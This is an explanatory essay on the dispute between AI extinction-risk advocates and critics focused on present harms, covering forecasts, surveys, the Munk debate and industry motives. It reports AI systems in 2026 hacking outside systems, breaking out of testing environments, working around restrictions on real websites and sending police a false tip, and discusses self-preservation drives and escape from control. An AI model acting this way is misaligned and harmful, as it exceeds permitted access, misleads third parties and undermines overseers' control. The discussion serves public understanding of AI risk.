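That last judgement, that AI is too incompetent to be dangerous, is hard to reconcile with Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A collection of failures also can't show how often AI fails, since the researchers deliberately left out the successes. But their case for checking that products work before selling them is still strong. Mathematicians could check every line of the proof by computer, whereas an unemployed person accused of fraud may be unable to check anything and may wait two years for somebody else to do it.

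### Builders and "digital minds"

Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". The question of accountability arose in 2026, when an experimental OpenAI agent hacked into other companies' systems. Tegmark treated the incident as an early sign of machines escaping control. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objected to news reports that the model had "gone rogue", because they directed attention away from the company. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell who signed the 2023 statement), who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Its staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

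This is a good reason to blame OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless. In a 2025 CBS News interview reported by Fortune, Hinton compared AI to a cute tiger cub that might want to kill its owner when it grows up. A zookeeper who leaves the cage open is responsible for what follows, but the tiger is still dangerous. An investigator could hold OpenAI liable and also want to know why the model used the opening. Melanie Mitchell's point about the off switch is reassuring only if people notice in time and the switch still works, which Tegmark doubts will be true of more capable systems.

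Gebru and colleagues also disliked talk of AI minds because they thought it deceives people into believing that a sentient being is behind the text, so that they trust the output too readily. Such talk also makes the workers behind the product easier to overlook. Gebru told Time that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

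The statement also dismissed "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, a claim that AI's progress in mathematics and programming has since made outdated. Its warning about false trust does not depend on AI being weak. If anything, a more fluent chatbot is easier to mistake for a person, and by 2025 Tegmark himself was accusing chatbots of driving users to psychosis and self-harm.

Gebru and colleagues said the people deciding should include immigrants facing "digital border walls", traumatised content moderators, artists and gig workers. Consulting them is fair, and they know things the builders don't, as Buolamwini did when the software failed to detect her face. This argument does not favour present harms in particular, because extinction would affect everyone. The signatories of the pause letter had also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues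 agreed, but they also objected to leaving them to academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money.

### Hinton and Whittaker

The dispute became more personal in May 2023, just after Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about AI. Korn, in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, reports that Hinton described himself to CNN as a scientist who had "suddenly realized" that AI systems were becoming smarter than people. In the same interview, Hinton said that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. Gebru had left Google in late 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper (she says the company fired her; Google maintains that she resigned).

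Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, answered Hinton in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google employees against a military drone contract and left the company in 2019; she says she was forced out. She found it "stunning" that anybody would deny that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers were existential. She took Hinton's remark to mean that those harms did not threaten his own existence. She also complained that he had not supported her, Gebru or Margaret Mitchell when they took risks inside Google. Mitchell similarly told Fortune (2023) that it was a privilege to skip over discrimination and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

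Hinton later told Rolling Stone India that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and had kept quiet about her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still considered machines replacing humans the more serious threat, but said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". He told PBS that many other people were already discussing those problems and he wanted to talk about a different one. That is a reasonable choice for one scientist, but Whittaker's complaint was about whom the public listens to. In her view, women, particularly Black women, had raised the earliest and most specific concerns, and people found them easy to ignore until a man known as the "godfather of AI" spoke up.

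Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "existential." Hinton used the word for the survival of humanity, while Whittaker used it for the survival of particular people and communities. Bostrom had separated the two in 2002, when he granted that a disaster from which humanity recovers could still be terminal for the people it destroys. By Bostrom's definition, Hinton was right that biased software is not an existential risk, but that doesn't lessen the harm to someone who loses a home or goes to jail because of it.

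They disagreed about facts as well. Whittaker saw no evidence that large models were conscious, and she pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. Tegmark would answer the first point with his example of a heat-seeking missile, which can kill without being conscious. The second objection is better, but it is hard to reconcile with her argument that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. If she is right, those corporations would also decide whether to unplug the servers, and they have a strong financial reason not to.

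### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object more broadly to the people who warn about extinction. In a 2024 paper, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these share hopes of enhancing human beings, creating superintelligence or spreading through space, or a belief that careful calculation should guide how people do good. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements' goals go back to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They think that the racism and contempt for disabled people found in eugenics survive in the movement to build artificial general intelligence, and that developers use the language of safety to escape accountability.

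*The TESCREAL Bundle* mainly criticizes the wish to build artificial general intelligence. On its page about the paper, Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents it as an explanation of why general intelligence became a dominant goal. The paper also addresses fear of extinction, because many of the people who hope for general intelligence also fear that it could end humanity. Gebru and colleagues had already pointed to a connection in their 2023 statement. A footnote to the pause letter had listed eugenics among examples of technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and they objected that the harm from eugenics was real and continuing.

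The account is partly right as history. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who did much to start the field of AI safety, both called themselves transhumanists, and effective altruism strongly influenced the field. But the acronym makes a loose collection of groups look like a single movement. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, objected that it lumps together quite different philosophies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who has no such allegiance, called the concept highly polemical and said it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. The concept also doesn't fit some of the best-known people who warn about AI very well. Hinton says he changed his mind because of how fast the systems were improving, and Russell argues that the way engineers specify goals is flawed.

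Even if the warning that a superintelligence could escape human control were traced to eugenics, that would not show it is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression while campaigning for eugenics, and researchers now use both methods to expose racial discrimination. Whether a superintelligence would escape control depends on how such machines work, just as the error rates in *Gender Shades* depend on how the tested software performs.

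An idea's origins matter more when it is a value judgement. If a tradition treated some people's lives as less worthwhile, its heirs should check whether they still discount those people when deciding which harms are serious. This is a fair challenge to a longtermist who would neglect people today for the sake of trillions who might live later. It has less force against Tegmark's argument about expected deaths, which works even if only people alive now count, and all count equally. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures for each, instead of general intelligence. Someone afraid of superintelligence could want the same without accepting any of their claims about eugenics.

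### Whose interests the warnings serve

Some critics also suspect that fear of extinction is good for business. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this argument in *The AI Con* (2025), saying that promises of utopia and warnings of doom both make AI look immensely powerful. The argument returned in the autumn of 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

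In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, Philip Ball argued that the industry had taught the public how to react. Companies had promoted a myth of super-smart men making technology that nobody else could understand, and had presented its progress as close to a law of nature. Once people believe this, they treat the builders as the only experts, even on whether the builders are dangerous. Ball thinks the companies have come to believe the myth themselves, and he does not accuse them of simple fraud. In his September article, he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but objected that nobody had asked how Hubinger arrived at his number.

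Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also sets aside whether the CEOs are sincere. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown that September, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard found the timing suspicious and thought talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid those complaints. Whether it draws attention away from them is a separate question. The timing is weak evidence, because the OpenAI hacking incident and Coxon's resignation would also explain why the subject came up. Lennard's article also mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the panic, which is hard to square with the idea that the warnings were a sales campaign.

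The strongest reply is that many of the people warning about existential risk want laws that AI companies would oppose. In his 2025 CBS News interview, Hinton complained that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was already hardly any, and he asked the public to put pressure on governments. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that governments should be prepared, as a last resort, to bomb data centres. No company would fund advocacy for such measures. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, also combined fear of AI with a demand for aggressive regulation, writing in The Nation, a left-wing magazine unsympathetic to Silicon Valley.

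The argument is stronger against the companies themselves. In 2023 Altman and Hassabis did not agree to the proposed pause, which would have required some sacrifice, but they did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction, which required none. Four leading companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to stop at dangerous thresholds. It is sensible to give little weight to a chief executive's warning until the company accepts a limit that someone else can enforce.

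Even an enforceable limit might benefit AI companies if they wrote it. The anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller (2026) raises this worry in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. He considers letting the companies decide how the public governs them a more immediate danger than the machines. Large firms can afford licences and paperwork that would ruin a small competitor, so a safety law could strengthen the concentration of power that Gebru and Bender oppose. This is a reason to look closely at who drafts a law and who pays to comply with it, but a company can also profit from a true warning, so it isn't a reason to think the danger is invented.

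## Researchers who belong to neither side

Several prominent people in the field hold views that fit neither Tegmark's side nor Gebru's. For example, a researcher can doubt that AI will kill everyone without questioning the motives of people who fear it, or want strict rules for AI companies without expecting superintelligence soon.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Soon after the Statement on AI Risk, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* why they would not rank extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Three of the four work at Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio also works, and the fourth is a vice president at Google. They grant that a superintelligence could in principle cause extinction, and assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build one. But they think that before causing extinction it would have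 to pass several "checkpoints" where people could see the danger growing and step in.

Richards and colleagues begin with biology, because people who fear extinction often argue, as Tegmark did with the rhinos, that intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. The researchers reply that intelligence doesn't decide such cases. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants. One species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. The researchers then ask whether AI could do any of these things to people.

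AI does not currently compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A system that killed them would cut off its own supplies unless machines could already run the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories and build data centres without human help. Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take a long time, since robotics advances more slowly than software, and each major step towards it would be a checkpoint. Until then, they argue, a superintelligence would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

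AI can't hunt people either, unless someone gives it weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues want people to do everything they can to stop governments from building autonomous weapons of that kind, whether or not the AI is superintelligent. AI can't ruin the climate by itself, because people decide how many data centres to build.

A superintelligence might get round all this by manipulating people into doing the work. Richards and colleagues answer that the best defence is to tackle the manipulation that already happens, with training and software like those now used against phishing. This answer is weak, because lessons that help an office worker spot a fake email might not help against a system more persuasive than any person. An AI also wouldn't need to trick anyone into building it a power plant or an automated factory if companies expected to profit from them.

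A checkpoint also works only if somebody is willing to stop there, and four leading AI companies have already weakened or dropped their promises to pause at dangerous thresholds. AI's dependence on people is a better protection against extinction than against loss of control, because AI could control the people it depends on, as farmers control their cattle.

Even so, the argument exposes a gap in Tegmark's. A machine more intelligent than people would still need physical means to kill them all, and those means do not yet exist. Both sides can watch for them to develop. A sceptic who accepts the argument should become more worried as factories begin to run without people or as armies hand weapons over to software.

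Richards and colleagues also object to the reasoning from high stakes, which they compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. In such reasoning, any chance above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, outweighs everything else. This is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but Tegmark's calculation used a finite number of deaths and still came to millions when he cut the odds a hundredfold. The real disagreement is about the odds, which Richards and colleagues don't estimate. They use Tegmark's asteroid example against him, pointing out that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

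These researchers have priorities similar to Gebru's and Bender's: they want governments to deal first with surveillance, disinformation, biased systems and concentrated power. Yet they think current models arguably have some understanding of the world, and they support some research into existential risk. They complain that many people in AI ethics dismiss progress in AI altogether, and say this makes it hard to discuss AI's benefits.

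### The Munk Debate

Tegmark debated two other sceptics in Toronto on 22 June 2023, at a sold-out event in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after the speakers argue. He and Bengio defended the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" against LeCun, who worked at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023).

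The two opponents had little in common beyond their conclusion. The table condenses a summary from von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). He openly favoured Tegmark and Bengio, so his summary may not be entirely fair to their opponents.

| Question | Tegmark and Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
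| Would it seek power? | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| Why not make the risk a priority? | They would | Too much caution stifles innovation | It takes attention from present harms |

Mitchell's last answer places her close to the present-harms framing, but LeCun's does not place him there, because he worried that people would be too careful with AI. He compared the risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark put the risk from AI above 10 percent, so if LeCun's comparison is taken literally, their estimates differed by a factor of at least ten million.

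Both opponents' arguments look weaker now than they did then. Mitchell expected AI to stay below human ability for a long time, but it has not done so in mathematics. LeCun's argument relied on people not building unsafe AI. But according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's in the 2026 hacking incident, had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The two companies announced the incidents about a week apart. The models did not threaten humanity, but both companies had failed to contain them.

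Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The first figures were 61 percent in favour and 39 percent against, but the final tally was 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

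The three-point swing means very little, because nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied to the email, and a change in who replied could account for it. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals can't show that, since they would be the same if 10 percent had moved one way and 7 percent the other. About two-thirds of the people who voted thought AI posed an existential threat, both before and after hearing two well-known researchers argue that it didn't.

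### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, are sceptical mainly about how quickly AI will change things. They published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they call AI "normal" because they class it with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet, which changed almost everything but took time to do so.

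Their main argument concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces this focus to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book explains economic competition between great powers by how widely they use new technologies. Suppose a laboratory invents a much better system for judging mortgage applications. Nothing changes for applicants until a company turns it into a product, a bank tests and buys it, regulators accept it, and staff reorganise their work around it. Rare but serious errors can delay each step, and a better model does not remove delays caused by law, habit and money.

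If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to find and correct failures. They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, to restrictions on who may build powerful models. They worry that restrictions would leave only a few companies controlling the technology, so that one company's failure could do more damage. Gebru and Bender also fear concentrated power, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not write their essay to defend the present-harms framing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the essay as a shift away from their earlier project, AI Snake Oil, which dealt with present and near-term effects.

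A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "normal" in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. In an interview, Narayanan had described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. He and Kapoor expect people to keep the job of controlling AI systems. But an executive who approves whatever the AI recommends has only nominal control, even if companies took decades to reach that point.

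The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a far faster timetable. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself, and they think superintelligence could follow. The two forecasts are strongly opposed, but their authors later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together for Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both groups tried to find something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, couldn't. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

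Much of the text concerns what they call "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Their main points of agreement were these:

- AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but strong AGI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it within a decade.
- AI systems might beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
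- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current ones run critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check them, and whistleblowers need better protection.
- Governments need their own experts, partly so that they can detect a company whose AI is rapidly improving in secret.
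- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it against threats such as cyberattacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not settle their main dispute with the *AI 2027* authors. Three of those authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think a laboratory can't produce strong AGI by itself, because the system would have to learn from use in the real world, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. The *AI 2027* authors think solving alignment will be essential, because other ways of controlling AI will fail against superhuman systems.

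A forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis more than two years before that date. Because a mathematician guided much of the work, the proof doesn't strictly refute the forecast, but it suggests that even the faster scenario was too conservative.

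The text also falls well short of an agreement between the safety and ethics camps. None of its eleven points covers bias, content moderators' pay, or compensation for people harmed by algorithms. But it does show that people who disagree about whether superintelligence is years or generations away can still ask for the same audits.

### Gary Marcus and the Coxon dispute

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, signed the pause letter but not the Statement on AI Risk. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on the technology. He was more worried about misuse. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he imagined somebody using AI to manipulate financial markets, the United States wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating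 to nuclear war. He also feared that elections would go to whoever was best at spreading disinformation, but on extinction he said only that he didn't know.

The question came back in September 2026 with Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic was also discussed by Ball and other critics. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

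Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that the researcher criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build the technology first because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

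Other people attacked Coxon personally. Two days after the resignation, Marcus posted *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), in which he defended Coxon against false claims about his career and an unsupported accusation that he was a Democratic operative. But Marcus also objected to Coxon's television appearance, in which Coxon told the presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years.

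Marcus thought that Coxon, who had worked at both companies, could testify to what their staff believed. Marcus found it terrifying that people would keep building something they thought might kill everyone, but he thought Coxon was guessing about whether it would and had no special expertise on that question. In an earlier post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he called Coxon's account exaggerated about timing but plausible about the thinking inside the laboratories.

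He presumes superintelligence will come eventually. But he argues that even a superintelligent machine that aimed to take over would need a way to kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would do that. He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know little about how wars work.

Tegmark would reply that the rhinos couldn't have predicted how they would die either. That is a fair reason not to demand an exact plan. But without some account of how the killing would happen, nobody can check whether people would have a chance to stop it, and the odds remain a matter of opinion.

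Marcus also accuses those he calls "Doomers" of making the companies they fear richer and more powerful. In his view, whenever they warn that AI will kill everyone, investors put in billions more. He counts the pause letter, which he signed, among their publicity successes. He offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, which the companies' products and rapid progress might explain just as well.

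The reaction to Coxon was more mixed than Marcus's theory would predict. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Grech reports in *Dario Is Right* (2026) that Altman made the same promise within hours and that President Trump soon dismissed the whole idea as a "sick conspiracy".

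### Does the label make itself true?

People who disagree this much about what AI can do, how fast it will spread and whom to regulate do not fit on a line with Tegmark at one end and Gebru at the other. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make the same argument about the field as a whole in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They debunk the stereotypes that the "ethics" side cares about social harms, sees their causes as social and regards recent claims about AI as hype, and that the "alignment" side cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical and believes the hype.

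Their evidence for overlap comes mostly from the two sides' demands and complaints. Both sides want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. Both think technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously, and blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. They also fear that design flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later.

The usual names for the camps, "short-term" and "long-term", are misleading because they suggest that bias will soon go away and that loss of control can't cause harm this decade. Both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't, so the dispute doesn't follow ordinary political lines either.

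Bristow and colleagues also list groups that the two stereotypes leave out, including security professionals, open-source developers, people outside rich countries, and "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Some of these people disagree with both camps about whether AI needs restraint at all. This disagreement makes the overlap between safety and ethics easier to see, but Bristow and colleagues accept that the two sides differ, above all about how likely AI is to escape human control.

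Bristow and colleagues fear that if journalists and researchers keep describing two hostile camps, the description could become self-fulfilling. A person with mixed views may feel pressure to choose a camp, or may keep quiet for fear of being the only one who disagrees. Each camp then hears mostly from the other's most extreme members, expects hostility and becomes less willing to cooperate. Political scientists call the first part of this process sorting and regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people say openly when they agree with the other side, because a listener is more likely to trust agreement from an unexpected source.

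The mechanism is plausible. In the autumn of 2026, for example, an argument about AI quickly became an argument about character. The blogger Scott Alexander had challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined because he thought such debates were confrontational and bad for finding the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander agreed with him about debates but called his public writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker's next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), distinguished AI safety from AI doom, a distinction that is lost if everyone has to be for or against the "doomers".

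But one quarrel can't establish that the label causes the division. Bristow and colleagues rely on comparisons with climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, and they withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every example. A better test would be to compare how often safety and ethics researchers worked together before and after the press took up the idea of two camps in 2023. Even a sharp fall in collaboration would be ambiguous, because Hinton's remark about Gebru and Whittaker's reply gave people reasons to keep their distance that were unrelated to what journalists called them.

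## What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree on four questions: how capable AI will become and how soon, whether very capable systems would escape human control, how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a harm that is certain, and what counts as evidence. A person's answer to one doesn't settle the others. LeCun expects superintelligence but thinks people will keep it docile. Someone could accept all of Tegmark's forecasts and still think society should first help the people AI has already hurt.

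### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Researchers have often described the split as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels run four distinctions together:

- capabilities: whether to study present AI systems or far more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future
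- certainty: whether to study problems that people understand well or more speculative ones
- extremity: whether to study problems of every size or concentrate on the largest

These distinctions are matters of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. The bank's mortgage system uses present technology, but if its refusals stop families from building wealth, their grandchildren could be poorer. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such lasting effects of ordinary systems because neither label covers them.

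The labels can also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and argued that it was therefore no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the argument in Bostrom's book, which Etzioni was criticising, had never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over whether working on the problem now was important and could achieve anything.

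The two sides have both empirical disagreements and normative ones, which concern what people ought to value. Evidence could eventually show how fast AI improves and whether people can control it, but it could not settle whether researchers should help the worst-off people first, or whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people who will live later.

### How capable AI will become, and how soon

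*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a smaller survey in 2022, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2060.

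The dates researchers forecast are a poor basis for anyone's plans because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation and got 2116, though that question sounds nearly the same as the one about tasks. Even on the question about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability put the even-odds date 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

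Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. To qualify as artificial general intelligence, a system would have to outperform 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every office-type occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

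Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. In a later survey, the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

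Mathematics has produced the biggest surprise. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 39 tasks, solving a Millennium Prize problem was among the four they put furthest in the future. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these problems. Experts on the institute's panel later gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2030, according to Bazir. Alpöge and Claude solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

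These proofs are strong evidence against the charge that AI's abilities are hype. A reader may mistake a chatbot's fluency for intelligence, but fluency can't get a faulty proof past a computer that checks each line. Events have made Tegmark's view of how capable AI will become much more plausible.

The proofs don't show that every AI product works, since most products have nothing like a proof checker to catch their mistakes. A company whose AI proves a famous conjecture could still exaggerate what its hiring tool can do. The proofs also don't show that AI can improve itself without limit, or that a system that excels at mathematics would seek power.

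### Whether capable systems would escape control

People who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about whether it is a tool or an agent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate nine statements about AI risk. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The experts' answers formed two clusters. Experts in the "tool" cluster thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those in the "agent" cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

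The table gives average answers from the people in Field's sample, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
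| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differed far more about whether people could switch off an advanced AI than about whether it might try to keep itself running. Many academics and engineers seem to accept that it might try, but to doubt that it would succeed.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. People who already cared about AI safety may also have been more likely to reply.

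Field also found that less concerned experts tended to know less about AI safety. Of the experts, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The term refers to Tegmark's point that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", the supervision of stronger AI that Tegmark and his MIT colleagues modelled, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

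Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also gave participants one of four short readings, including a passage by Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of them clearly changed people's minds. A few minutes' reading teaches people little about the research, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage might have changed people's views more than the news article did.

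The "tool" cluster does not match the present-harms framing, because its members tended to want general intelligence sooner, while Gebru and Bender want companies to stop pursuing it. Field did not ask which harms should come first, although one respondent volunteered that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

Since then, AI companies have reported relevant behaviour outside the laboratory. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes one case in which a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police false information through a site about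 unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

This counts against the simplest version of the "tool" view, since an ordinary tool doesn't look for a way past an obstacle. The delay in Philadelphia also supports the worry that people may not notice in time to use an off switch. But Anthropic called the impact minimal and responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could not have done if the system were beyond its control.

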